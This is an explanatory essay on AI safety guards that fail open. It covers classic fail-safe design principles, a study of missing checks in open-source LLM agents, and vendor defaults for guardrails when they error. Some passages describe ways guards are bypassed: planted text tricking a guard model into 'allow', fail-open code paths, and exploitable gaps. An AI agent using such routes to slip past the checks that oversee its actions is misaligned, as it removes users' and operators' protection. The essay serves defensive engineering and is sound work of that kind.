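# Security theatre in AI safety checks: guards that fail open and the false confidence they create

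## What a guard is and what it means to fail open

An AI safety guard is a check placed between an AI system and its effects on the world, meant to block whatever a policy forbids. A chatbot's operator may use one guard to block harmful requests before they reach the model and another to block harmful answers before they reach the user. Language models now also run commands and edit files on people's machines, so many guards inspect actions as well. Operators rely on guards because no training method guarantees how a model will behave on every input. But a guard can stop protecting anything while the software keeps running, the work gets done and no alarm goes off. Security engineers have written about this problem since at least the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

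A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and change software. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program called the harness sends it text and carries out the operations its replies request, such as writing a file or running a command. Each request is a tool call. In the example used here, the harness sends each tool call and a written policy to a second language model before running the call, and asks for one word, "allow" or "deny". The guard is this second model and the code that consults it.

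Suppose a developer asks the agent to free some disk space, and the model replies with a tool call that would delete a folder of photographs outside the project. The policy forbids deleting anything outside the project, but the guard protects the photographs only if four steps work, and each can fail without alerting anyone. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where open-source agents act on a model's reply, and its cases include a real failure at each step.

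1. The call reaches the guard. If the harness can run commands by two routes and consults the guard on only one, a call on the other route simply runs. SWE-agent, a coding agent, enforces its limit of one action per reply only when the reply arrives in one particular format.
2. The guard judges the call. If the second model answers "allow" where the policy says no, the log shows an ordinary approval. The surrounding code can cause a bad judgement too: the optional policy checker in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, judges a call against an empty policy when the tool has none of its own.
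3. The reply becomes a verdict. The second model returns text, which the harness has to turn into a decision. STORM, a research agent, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and then tests only whether the answer begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves the topic.
4. The verdict takes effect. The harness has to read the verdict and hold the call back. In a test of skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a click in every run, and the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

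An accuracy figure for a guard model normally measures only the second step. If the model refuses 95% of the forbidden calls it sees, and 90% of forbidden calls reach it, the guard stops at most 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all forbidden calls. The share is lower still if the harness parses a reply wrongly or fails to act on a verdict.

### Fail open and fail closed

A guard's check of an item can end in allow, deny, or no valid answer. The guard may give no valid answer because the server running its model is down, the request times out, or the reply is empty or runs to a paragraph when the harness expected one word. A guard that fails open lets the action proceed when it cannot give a valid verdict, while one that fails closed stops the action.

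Failing open and failing closed can differ by one line of code. A harness that fails closed runs the call only if the verdict is "allow", whereas one that fails open runs it unless the verdict is "deny".

| Verdict | Fail closed: run only on "allow" | Fail open: stop only on "deny" |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | call runs | call runs |
| Deny | call does not run | call does not run |
| No valid answer | call does not run | call runs |

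A developer who tests the guard with a few harmless and a few forbidden calls will see the same results from both designs, because they differ only when the guard breaks. One program can also contain both. STORM's topic check rejects the topic if the request to the model raises an error, but accepts it if the model returns an answer the programmer did not plan for.

The standard argument for failing closed appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credited to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Access is denied by default, and the system identifies the conditions for granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that designers of a large system will think some objects through badly, and that refusing access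 to those objects is safer. They also argued that faults are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission, because they tend to lock out people who should have access. If the mechanism instead picks out what to exclude, a fault tends to let things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The same asymmetry applies to the coding agent. If its guard fails closed, the agent can do nothing, and the developer knows within minutes. But if the guard fails open, the agent finishes its tasks as usual, and nobody has a reason to investigate until they find their photographs missing.

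People use "fail-safe" for both failing closed and failing open. For Saltzer and Schroeder, the safe state is refusal. A later review of their principles, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The word came to mean the opposite as well because, for somebody inside a burning shop, the safe door is the one that opens. The lock trade accordingly calls an electric lock "fail-safe" if it releases when the power goes out and "fail-secure" if it stays shut. In some current software, "fail-safe" likewise describes a check that lets the action through on an error. A reader who meets the word in a product's documentation therefore has to find out whether an error blocks the action or allows it.

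### What a guard needs in order to hold

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with one door and a guard at the door. The guard is no use if the wall has a second door, so their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check the authority for every access to every object. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. It requires a reliable way to tell where each request came from. It also requires designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. In a coding agent, complete mediation could fail, for example, when a session resumes after a crash, when the agent starts a second agent, or when a user clicks "always allow this command".

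Three years earlier, James Anderson had made the same demand in a planning study for the United States Air Force, as one of three requirements for a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. The monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a piece of hardware that comes close to meeting all three requirements. A special register holds two numbers: the lowest memory address a program may use, and how many locations beyond it the program may also use. Extra circuitry on the path to memory compares every address with those numbers, so no memory access skips the check. An ordinary program cannot change the numbers, because the processor accepts new ones only while a particular bit is on, and the program cannot turn that bit on without also handing control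 to a supervisor program. The check is a comparison of numbers, which an engineer can inspect.

The coding agent's guard compares badly with this. Whether the harness always invokes it depends on how the harness is written. Whether it is tamper-proof depends, among other things, on whether the agent can edit the settings file that switches it on. A guard that consists of a language model fails the size requirement because nobody can verify the model by inspection. The code that routes calls to the model, reads its reply and enforces the verdict can still be small. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for keeping such code small also applies here. Mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, so somebody has to find them by reading the program line by line, which is practical only for a short program. They also cautioned that their principles work best as warnings. A design that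 breaks one calls for a careful review, which may conclude that the breach is unimportant.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws, lists failing open as "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". The entry, *CWE-636*, covers any product whose design makes it fall back, on an error, to a state less secure than other states available to it. This includes a program that drops to its weakest encryption as well as a guard that lets an action through. In one of the entry's examples, the table that a network switch uses to direct traffic overflows, and the switch may start broadcasting all traffic to everyone. The network keeps working, but an eavesdropper can now listen. *CWE-636* attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and says that at the least the weakness leaves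 administrators with a false sense of security.

The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of security risks in web applications, includes a related category, A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, an article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, gives systems that "fail open" when they should deny access as one example, and advises developers to design systems that fail closed. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, which draws on OWASP's release candidate of November 2025, assigns 24 weaknesses to the category. One is CWE-636, and another is the unchecked return value, which fairly describes what went wrong in skyvern. The category also includes division by zero and error messages that leak sensitive information, so a count of A10 flaws would include more than guards that fail open.

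Nobody has a good count of guards that fail open. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-636 in late August 2026. The newest was an advisory about OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent whose handlers for a chat service could "fall open" when one field was missing. The database marks that advisory as withdrawn because it duplicates another. The total is probably a poor guide to how common the problem is. MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report such design flaws publicly, because the flaws are hard to fix.

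### Security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier has defined security theatre first by its purpose and later by its effect. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) called it security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) applied the term to measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". Both essays use the example of the National Guard troops posted in American airports after the attacks of September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. In 2007 Schneier thought that posting them was probably right, because the public was more afraid than the danger warranted. Whether security theatre does harm is a separate question.

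The definition by effect is more useful for AI guards, because few developers set out to build a sham, and a guard that worked in March and broke in April was still built in good faith. But "without doing anything" is too strict, since a guard that receives half of the dangerous calls does do something. A workable definition of security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them correspondingly safer. This keeps Schneier's main point, that security is both a feeling and a reality and that people make bad trade-offs when the two differ.

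A guard can fail to protect in three different ways. First, it can fail by error, as when the second model's server times out and the harness lets the deletion go ahead. This requires no adversary, and the loss of protection can last as long as the outage. Second, it can be tricked, as when somebody plants text in a file that the agent reads, and the text leads the second model to answer "allow". The guard did run in this case, and adversarial testing can measure how often it judges wrongly. Third, it may never have worked. Codewhale, another coding agent, has a feature that runs code from a model's reply, and its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed", meaning walled off from the rest of the machine. Weng and colleagues found that the code runs with no sandbox and no approval. Like the empty guns, this guard offers no protection, and a better model would not help because no model is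 judging the code.

### Three strengths of rule

Rules also differ in strength, even when no guard has failed. Weng and colleagues sort rules into three levels by what it takes to violate them, and the rule about deleting files can exist at any of the three.

At the weakest level, the developer writes into the agent's prompt that it must not delete anything outside the project. Nothing verifies that the model complied, so the rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or text it reads leads it to ignore the rule. At the middle level, the harness works out which folder a delete command refers to and refuses if the folder lies outside the project. This rule fails only if the check has a bug. At the strongest level, the agent runs under a user account that has no permission to touch other folders, so the deletion cannot happen, whatever any model writes. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle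 of least privilege, under which every program gets only the powers its job requires, supports this approach. They used "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may reach an object, so a program without the ticket cannot misuse that object.

The coding agent's guard belongs to both of the two lower levels. The harness enforces the verdict in code, so a "deny" stops the call. But the verdict comes from a language model prompted to apply a policy, so the judgement is only as dependable as a model's response to any other prompt. A developer who says that "code blocks dangerous deletions" is right about the blocking, but the model decides which deletions are dangerous.

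Weng and colleagues say that a rule at the strongest level never fails. That follows from their definition, but in practice it holds only until somebody restores the power the rule removed. Their study includes such a case in khoj, a personal-assistant agent. A feature that fetches web pages could also reach internal addresses on the server, and the developers had warned that it must stay off in any installation with more than one user. Once an administrator switched it on, every user's chat could use it, and in a test, an account with no special privileges fetched an internal page through ordinary conversation.

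## When the check returns no valid verdict

A guard that calls a language model can fail to get a usable verdict in at least six ways. The model may take too long to answer, or the network may fail. The reply may be empty, or the program may be unable to read a verdict from it. The policy may be missing, or the guard's own code may hit an error.

The guard sketched below lets a tool call run in all six cases. The lines under `except` run only when an operation raises an exception, which is how a program signals that something has failed.

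```
function guard(call):
    try:
        policy = policies.get(call.tool, "")     # missing policy: use an empty one
        reply = ask_model(policy, call, timeout = 5 seconds)
        if reply is empty:
            return "allow"                       # empty reply
        verdict = parse(reply)
        if verdict is not "allow" or "deny":
            return "allow"                       # reply does not parse
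        return verdict
    except Timeout:
        return "allow"                           # model too slow
    except NetworkError:
        return "allow"                           # model out of reach
    except AnyOtherError:
        return "allow"                           # everything else
```

A programmer could defend most of these lines individually, because an agent that halts whenever a server is slow is irritating to use, and most of the calls it holds up are harmless. But a model usually takes longer to read a long command than a short one, so a command with a long script attached is more likely to time out and run without a verdict.

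The last branch covers errors the programmer did not foresee, including mistakes in the guard itself. Suppose an update to a software library renames the field that holds the reply's text. Every check then raises an exception, and the guard allows every call. Unlike an outage, which ends when the server recovers, this failure lasts until somebody notices it.

A wrong setting can make every reply empty in the same way. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for identifying rare diseases, used a version of Google's Gemma model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Unless the request explicitly turned the reasoning off, the reasoning text went into one field and the response field came back empty. This failure occurred silently early in development. The program was making diagnoses, but a guard with the same setting, written like the sketch, would have approved everything from its first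 day.

A missing policy is a slightly different case, because the model does return a well-formed verdict. If it is asked whether a call violates an empty policy, "allow" is the correct answer. *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, describes one way restrictions can be lost. Administrators can put rules in a protected folder, and these override each user's own. The program ignores the rules if the folder is not secure, so that somebody who has gained access to it cannot grant themselves extra powers. This is cautious when the rules grant permissions, but when they restrict permissions, one wrong folder setting removes the restrictions.

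A security policy in Gemini CLI can also fail because of a server's name. Users can connect the program to outside servers that supply more tools, and it builds each tool's full name by joining a prefix, the server's name and the tool's name with underscores. To apply a policy, it splits the full name at the first underscore after the prefix. It therefore reads the server name `my_server` as `my`, and a rule written for `my_server` may never match. Google's settings reference warns that an underscore in a server's name can make security policies "fail silently".

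All of this is avoidable. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for a gate between a language model and the robot it controls, rejects an ordinary action if a field is missing, a registry lookup fails or the policy checker raises an exception. The paper also warns against letting the controller run the model's raw action when the gate has crashed.

### A topic check that looks for one word

A guard can also fail open without containing any line that returns "allow" on an error. The topic check in STORM, a research agent, prompts a model to reply with either "Yes." or "No." and the number of the reason. The check rejects only replies that begin with "No", so any other reply passes, even one that doesn't follow the requested format.

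| Reply from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | approved |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | rejected |
| "no" | approved |
| "I can't help with this topic." | approved |
| empty text | approved |
| "Nothing here is inappropriate." | rejected |

Weng and colleagues point out the lowercase "no" and the refusal. The last two rows follow from how the test works. The refusal is the most troubling case because models tend to refuse the most objectionable requests, so the topics that most need rejecting may be the most likely to draw a reply the programmer did not plan for.

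The check does reject the topic when the request itself fails, so a developer who tested it by disconnecting the network would see it fail closed and could reasonably conclude that it was safe.

### How an error becomes an ordinary "allow"

Weng and colleagues found a more elaborate case in the policy enforcer of Gemini CLI. The enforcer gives a model the tool call and a policy, and expects it to answer allow, deny, or ask the user. Google's settings reference for Gemini CLI lists a "context-aware security checker" that appears to be the same feature. It is off by default, and it also uses a model to write the policy from the user's request.

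Five of the enforcer's six return paths allow the call. The enforcer allows it if the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails.

Two more guards come after the enforcer, and both fail closed, meaning they block the call if a checker raises an exception. They don't contain the problem, because the enforcer's failures never trigger them. A simplified version shows why, with one function representing both guards.

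```
function enforcer(call):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(policy, call)
        if reply is empty or does not parse:
            return ALLOW
        return the verdict in reply
    except AnyError:
        return ALLOW

function later_guard(call):
    try:
        return enforcer(call)
    except AnyError:
        return DENY
```

If the network is down, the request raises an exception inside the enforcer, which catches it and returns `ALLOW`. The later guard receives no exception, so it passes the `ALLOW` on. Its `DENY` line runs only if an exception escapes from the enforcer, but the enforcer catches every exception.

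The enforcer has four possible outcomes (allow, deny, ask the user, and error) but returns only the first three, with an error returned as "allow". Later code that sees only this value cannot tell a call the model approved from a call nobody judged. A fourth or fifth guard of the same kind would not help, because later layers add nothing for the failures that the enforcer swallows, and the combined miss rate for those failures is the enforcer's own. People often justify layered defences by calculating that three independent layers, each missing 1% of failures, together miss one in a million, but that calculation does not apply to these failures.

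Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the fault. A developer testing a later guard by itself would give it a checker that raises an exception, watch it deny the call, and record a pass. Each later guard works as designed, so the fault appears only when somebody breaks the connection to the model and watches what the assembled program does, as in fault injection.

The enforcer's design is defensible as long as users relax no other safeguards after switching it on. Google describes the feature as "an additional layer of protection", so a user whose enforcer fails is then no worse off than one who never switched it on. But the same settings file has a list of commands that skip the confirmation dialog, and someone who trusts the enforcer has a reason to make that list longer.

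### How Weng and colleagues looked for missing checks

STORM and Gemini CLI are two of 40 open-source agents that Weng and colleagues examined. They chose popular projects, each with more than 5,000 GitHub stars, and analysed 13.4 million lines of code in four programming languages. Their unit of analysis was the call site, where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. Automated analysis found 1,226 candidates, which model agents and human reviewers narrowed to 496.

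Missing checks are hard to count because they leave no trace in the code. People who read the code first also tend to accept its omissions. The researchers therefore had to work out what each call site should enforce without looking at what it did enforce. They gave the work to four agents, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and each saw only part of the material.

1. A specification agent read the code and described what the call was for. Each statement had to remain true if the developers replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
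2. A derivation agent saw only this description and listed the rules the call needed. It could include a rule only if it could describe a failure that would happen without it, if the rule blocked no legitimate behaviour, and if the other rules did not already imply it.
3. An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the rules it enforced.
4. A comparison agent took the description and both lists, and decided how well the code met each expected rule.

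For STORM's topic check, the derivation agent might write "approve a topic only on a clear yes", while the extraction agent might write "reject a reply that begins with No". The comparison agent would then record a gap between the two rules.

The comparison agent could give each rule one of five verdicts. A rule is satisfied if the code enforces it at the right stage, strongly enough and on every path. It is partial if the code covers only some cases, misplaced if the code enforces it too late or too weakly, missing if nothing corresponds to it, and conflicting if the code permits what the rule forbids. Every verdict except satisfied counts as a gap. All the rules expected at a call site make up its expected contract, and the 496 sites had 2,699 expected rules in total.

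Three authors then checked the agents' output, making 17,428 judgments. Two reviewed it independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked every item in the smaller steps and a sample in the two largest. The two reviewers' agreement was between 0.91 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, was much lower for some steps, including 0.60 for the expected rules and 0.33 for whether a description was free of implementation details. Weng and colleagues correctly explain that kappa drops when nearly all items get the same label, as happened here because the reviewers found most of the output correct. But a low kappa also suggests that the two reviewers often disagreed about which few items were wrong.

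The weakest point in the method is the specification agent, because it saw the code and could have carried the code's omissions into its description. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this kind of leak, and excluding them changed the share of unmet rules by less than one percentage point. Another 15% of the expected rules had no counterpart in the code, so the agent could not have copied them from it. A harder problem is that deciding which rules are "expected" takes judgment, and the authors concede that other analysts might admit slightly different ones. The reviewers also judged rules that a model had already proposed, which is an easier test to pass than having reviewers write their own rules and comparing the two sets.

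### Many checks, few complete ones

Of the 496 call sites, 82% have checks in code both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfy their whole expected contract. Weng and colleagues call this gap the central result of their study.

The contrast between 82% and 5.3% is real, but the two measures make it look larger than it is. A site counts toward the 82% if it has any check, even a weak one, on each side of the call, but it counts toward the 5.3% only if it meets every rule. With about five rules per site, developers who met 90% of their rules would have a perfect record at only about 59% of sites (0.9⁵), if failures were independent. The share of unmet rules is a fairer measure, and at 63% it is still poor. The median call site satisfies a third of its contract. The best of the 40 systems leaves 33% of its rules unmet, and the worst leaves 85%.

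Most gaps are partial, meaning the program checks for the right thing but only for some values or on some paths. This is clearest in the rules that apply after the model has replied. Code enforces 97% of the after-reply rules that the programs contain, but 72% of the after-reply rules that the call sites need have a gap. Programs tend to check whether a reply parses more often than whether its content is acceptable. The researchers counted 557 mechanisms that extract or tidy up a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that test a value against a permitted list or range. Much of this code exists to keep the program running, and returning a default is one way to do that.

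Often nobody is watching when a check returns no valid verdict. The researchers found that 48% of model outputs control what the program does or run as code, and 73% of these are never shown to a person.

Ten recurring patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps. The last two columns of the table come from a later stage of the study, which examined whether a gap could lead to harm.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Gaps | Systems | Exploitable | Missing rule on the attack chain |
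|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | program calls the model without checking what it sends | 330 | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| Over-broad authority | model has more tools than the job needs | 90 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| Underspecified prompt | request leaves out part of the task | 242 | 32 | 9 | 8 |
| Faulty request assembly | program alters the input or does not mark it off from instructions | 93 | 27 | 12 | 12 |
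| Partial format check | program checks only part of the reply's form | 249 | 32 | 72 | 11 |
| Unchecked content | program accepts the reply's content as it stands | 253 | 34 | 81 | 20 |
| Fail-open handling | program replaces an invalid reply with a default | 146 | 30 | 23 | 1 |
| Unvalidated action | program runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 28 | 26 | 23 |
| Prompt-only check | program asks the model to obey and never verifies | 43 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
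| Path-dependent check | check covers the main path only | 101 | 28 | 30 | 23 |

Fail-open handling accounts for 9% of the gaps but 44% of the conflicting verdicts (57 of 130). This makes sense because a program that substitutes "allow" for a missing verdict does what the rule forbids, whereas most other gaps leave a rule partly enforced.

The 146 cases include any call site that substitutes a default for an invalid reply or passes a failure on as a normal result, whatever the model's job there, so not all of them are guards that let dangerous actions through. In their list of patterns, Weng and colleagues give the example of JARVIS, a general-purpose agent that makes a tool call only if the model's reply contains "yes". A garbled reply makes the agent skip the call, which may spoil its answer but lets nothing forbidden through. The study does not report how many of the 146 used a permissive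 default.

### How many of the gaps an attacker could use

Most of the gaps are harmless from a security standpoint. In the last stage of the study, the researchers checked by hand whether a bad reply could travel from each gap to code that would act on it, and they excluded 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps. Of these, 716 arose before the model had replied and did not change what the later code did. In another 303, a different check or validator made the bad value harmless. This left 290 exploitable gaps, or 17%. Weng and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that almost none of the call sites are safe, a stronger claim than these figures support.

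The researchers then asked whether enforcing the missing rule would have stopped the attack. If an attack can pass through a model output, they count every gap in that output as exploitable, even gaps unrelated to the attack. Enforcing the missing rule would have broken the attack chain for 48 of the 290 gaps, narrowed it for 66, and made no difference for the other 176.

Fail-open handling scores very low on this test. It accounts for an ordinary share of the exploitable gaps, 23 of 146 (16%), but repairing the fail-open code would not have broken the chain in any of those 23 cases and would have narrowed it in only one. By comparison, when the gap was an unvalidated action, the missing rule lay on the chain in 23 of 26 cases.

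A plausible reason for the difference is that an attacker who can influence a guard model's output will try to make it return a well-formed "allow". That reply parses, so it never reaches the code that handles empty or garbled replies, and fixing that code would not hinder the attacker. Someone worried only about planted text should address unvalidated actions before fail-open handling.

The 114 gaps whose missing rule lay on a chain came from 60 separate mechanisms, since one faulty piece of code can cause several gaps. The researchers rated nine of the mechanisms critical and 21 high in severity. They fed the predicted bad value into each system's real code. In the 58 cases where that value had to come from a model's reply, they also tested whether a model would produce it, using up to ten wordings per test. In all, 38 of the 60 mechanisms triggered, two of them without a model. The researchers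 wrote patches of one to 366 lines, which stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and closed 23 of them completely.

These tests show that a mechanism can trigger, but they provide little evidence of how often it would. All of them replaced the agent's usual model with deepseek-v4-flash. The 22 mechanisms that never triggered offer little reassurance, because for 15 of them the model or a safety feature of the service running it declined to produce the harmful value. A developer who switches to another model could lose that protection even if the agent's code stays the same.

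### Failure without an attacker

The study was not designed to measure how often failing open matters, so "one in 23" does not prove that it rarely does. A gap counted as exploitable only if a bad reply, from an attacker or a model's own mistake, reached code that acted on it. A guard whose server is down sends no reply, so the last stage did not test outages and timeouts, the most obvious occasions for failing open. It also excluded any gap that needs a non-default setting, which would rule out the Gemini CLI enforcer because users have to switch it on.

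The study has some evidence of harm without an attacker. Of the 60 mechanisms, five need only a model error and 17 can start from either an error or an attack. In one test, JARVIS had to choose a tool from an empty list of candidates. The model made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue of tools, and JARVIS accepted the choice in all five runs. In another test, the model behind Codewhale, the coding agent that runs code from a model's reply without a sandbox, refused to run the attacker's code. But one refusal mentioned the marker Codewhale uses to find where code begins, and the program ran two fragments of the explanation as Python. Neither case involves a guard failing to return a valid verdict, but they show that models produce replies nobody planned for and that programs act on them.

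An experiment on ordinary faults gives some idea of the consequences. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models on tasks that required a count, in runs where a call to another program failed without raising an error. With no guard, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Adding a second model that saw the check results and gave advice reduced this only to 71.2%. When the harness withheld the failed value and accepted only counts it had checked, the figure fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents answered that they could not determine the count. The experiment did not test forbidden actions or measure how often faults occur.

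The harm from a guard that fails open also depends on what the agent tries to do while the guard is unavailable. Suppose an agent attempts one forbidden tool call a day and its guard is unavailable 1% of the time. If outages and forbidden calls are independent, an outage lets one forbidden call through every 100 days on average, or five a day across a company running 500 such agents. But if the agent and its guard depend on the same provider, an outage may stop both, and then nothing gets through. With a permanent fault, such as a renamed field or a setting that empties every reply, the agent works normally while the guard approves everything, so all 500 forbidden calls run every day until somebody finds the fault.

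## Whether to block or allow when the guard is down

If a program allows a call when its guard breaks, its developers may have overlooked that case, or they may have decided that stopping work would do more harm than an occasional unchecked call. Companies that publish guards have chosen different defaults for this situation.

### Defaults in current products

OpenAI Guardrails is a library that checks the text going into and coming out of a model. According to the February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a check that fails to run returns `tripwire_triggered=False` by default, and the program continues. A check that runs and finds nothing wrong returns the same value, so code that reads only this value treats a broken check as a pass. OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and offers a stricter "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an exception. The names follow the usage for electric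 locks, where a fail-safe lock opens when the power fails. A developer who knows "fail-safe" from Saltzer and Schroeder, who use it for denying access by default, will expect the opposite.

OpenAI's example of a failed check is an invalid model name. Under the default setting, a guard with a mistyped model name would never run.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, passes prompts and replies through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If this filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply arrives with the usual success code and an error object containing the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object, and a developer who wants the filter to fail closed has to write code that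 does this and withholds the reply.

The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the same Azure behavior, but its example puts the error in a field called `content_filter_result`, while the 2026 example uses `content_filter_results`. If the service now returns only the longer name, a program based on the older example would miss the error.

Google's guardrail for customer-service agents blocks the conversation by default if the guard's model has an error. Its `FailOpen` setting is false by default, according to Google Cloud's reference as of June 2026. But if the customer supplies a custom policy, that policy's own `fail_open` value overrides this setting. An administrator who checks only `FailOpen` could therefore believe that the guard fails closed when it does not.

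LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests to many companies' models and can send each request to an outside guard first. Whether it blocks or allows a request by default when a guard fails depends on which guard the operator connects. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, an interface for any guard that follows a standard format, has two settings. `unreachable_fallback` applies when the gateway cannot reach the guard, while `fail_on_error` applies to every error, including a reply the gateway cannot read. Both block by default. LiteLLM warns that switching off `fail_on_error` is "a complete bypass on failure", and the gateway logs each bypass at critical level so that operators can set an alert.

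The same gateway does the opposite for a commercial guard called Cygnal, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to break the policy. By default, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a request proceeds if Cygnal times out or if the score is missing or greater than 1. A third guard, described in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, blocks requests during an outage unless the operator chooses otherwise, and always blocks them on a configuration error. It makes sense to treat the two cases separately because a wrong setting, unlike most outages, does not resolve by itself.

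| Guard | Default on an error | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | allow | February 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI content filter | allow | April 2026 |
| Google Cloud prompt-security guardrail | block | June 2026 |
| LiteLLM generic interface | block | 2026 |
| Cygnal through LiteLLM | allow | 2026 |
| Prisma AIRS through LiteLLM | block | undated |
| Fiddler, errors inside its own service | allow | July 2026 |

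The last row involves two conflicting defaults. Fiddler sells a guard that looks for passwords and personal data, and it connects to LiteLLM through the generic interface. If the gateway cannot reach Fiddler, it blocks the request by default. But Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a second setting, `failure_mode`, which covers errors inside Fiddler's own service and defaults to "open". If a detector times out, Fiddler logs the failure but returns an ordinary success code with the verdict it uses for "no issues detected", so the gateway receives no sign of the failure. Gemini CLI's enforcer has the same fault, but here it is split between two companies' products.

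Fiddler says it kept the default for backward compatibility, and its sample configuration sets both layers to block. The setting also governs long inputs. Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default. In open mode, any message text beyond the limit goes to the model unscanned, even when every component is working.

A fail-open setting can also cover more than outages. The `fail_open` option of NeuralTrust, another guard vendor, applies to every reply except a success, including the codes for a rejected key and for too many requests. An operator who switches it on to survive outages will also let everything through if the guard's key expires or traffic exceeds its limit.

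### What blocking costs

The main argument for allowing calls during a guard outage is that most calls are harmless, so blocking them mostly stops legitimate work. Blocking also means the product can't be available more often than its guard. Suppose an agent is available 99.9% of the time and its guard 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently and the guard fails closed, the product works 0.999 × 0.995 = 99.4% of the time. The guard alone accounts for 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

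A guard that fails closed cuts off every user at once during an outage, and some of them may need help urgently. There is little direct evidence of this from outages, but blocks by working filters suggest what users would see. A developer on Microsoft's support forum described an assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccines from public-health sources. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but when a patient asked whether a rumour about autism was true, Azure's filter rejected the request before the model could reply. On Microsoft Q&A (2025), another developer wanted an agent to recognise when a user intended self-harm and call a tool built for such cases. According to the answer, the platform's filters can block such a message before the agent can act on it.

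Allowing is also easier to defend when the guard is one of several protections. A chatbot's model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, so some protection remains if the filter is down for ten minutes. The argument is weaker for an agent that deletes files or makes payments while nobody is watching, because its guard may be the only check and the action may be impossible to undo. LiteLLM similarly recommends failing open only to operators who need availability more than security.

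### A break-even calculation

The choice can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let *h* be the share of calls that are harmful among those that arrive while the guard is down. Let *H* be the cost of letting one harmful call run, and *B* the cost of blocking one harmless call. Allowing a call costs *hH* on average, because only harmful calls do damage. Blocking it costs (1 − *h*)*B*, because only harmless calls are a loss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

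*hH* > (1 − *h*)*B*, or equivalently *H* > *B*(1 − *h*)/*h*.

Suppose blocking a harmless call wastes ten cents' worth of somebody's time and one call in 10,000 is harmful. The break-even harm is then 0.10 × 0.9999/0.0001, or about $1,000. The operator should block calls during the outage if a typical harmful call would do more damage than that, and allow them otherwise. Losing the photographs in the running example might do more or less damage than that, depending on whether the developer has a backup.

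The result depends heavily on *h*, the share of calls that are harmful, which is the number an operator is least likely to know. If one call in 100 is harmful, the break-even falls to 0.10 × 0.99/0.01 = $9.90. An operator can measure the share on ordinary days, but the formula uses the share while the guard is down, which can be much higher. For example, the long commands that tend to time out may also be more likely to be harmful. An attacker who can break the guard on purpose raises the share much further.

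The calculation also works only if the failure lasts equally long under either policy, which is roughly true of an outage but not of a permanent fault. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a day, one of which is harmful and does $100 of damage. The formula favours allowing, since $100 is well below $1,000. Then somebody renames a field and every check starts to fail. If the policy is to block, the agent stops and a developer fixes the fault within an hour, after about 417 blocked calls costing $42. If the policy is to allow, nobody notices for 30 days, and the harmful calls cost $3,000.

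Multiplying the break-even harm by the ratio of the two durations accounts for this. With durations of one hour and 720 hours, the break-even harm falls from $999.90 to $1.39. An operator who is unsure whether failures would be noticed quickly should therefore lean towards blocking, even if each harmful call would do only modest damage.

### When an attacker causes the failure

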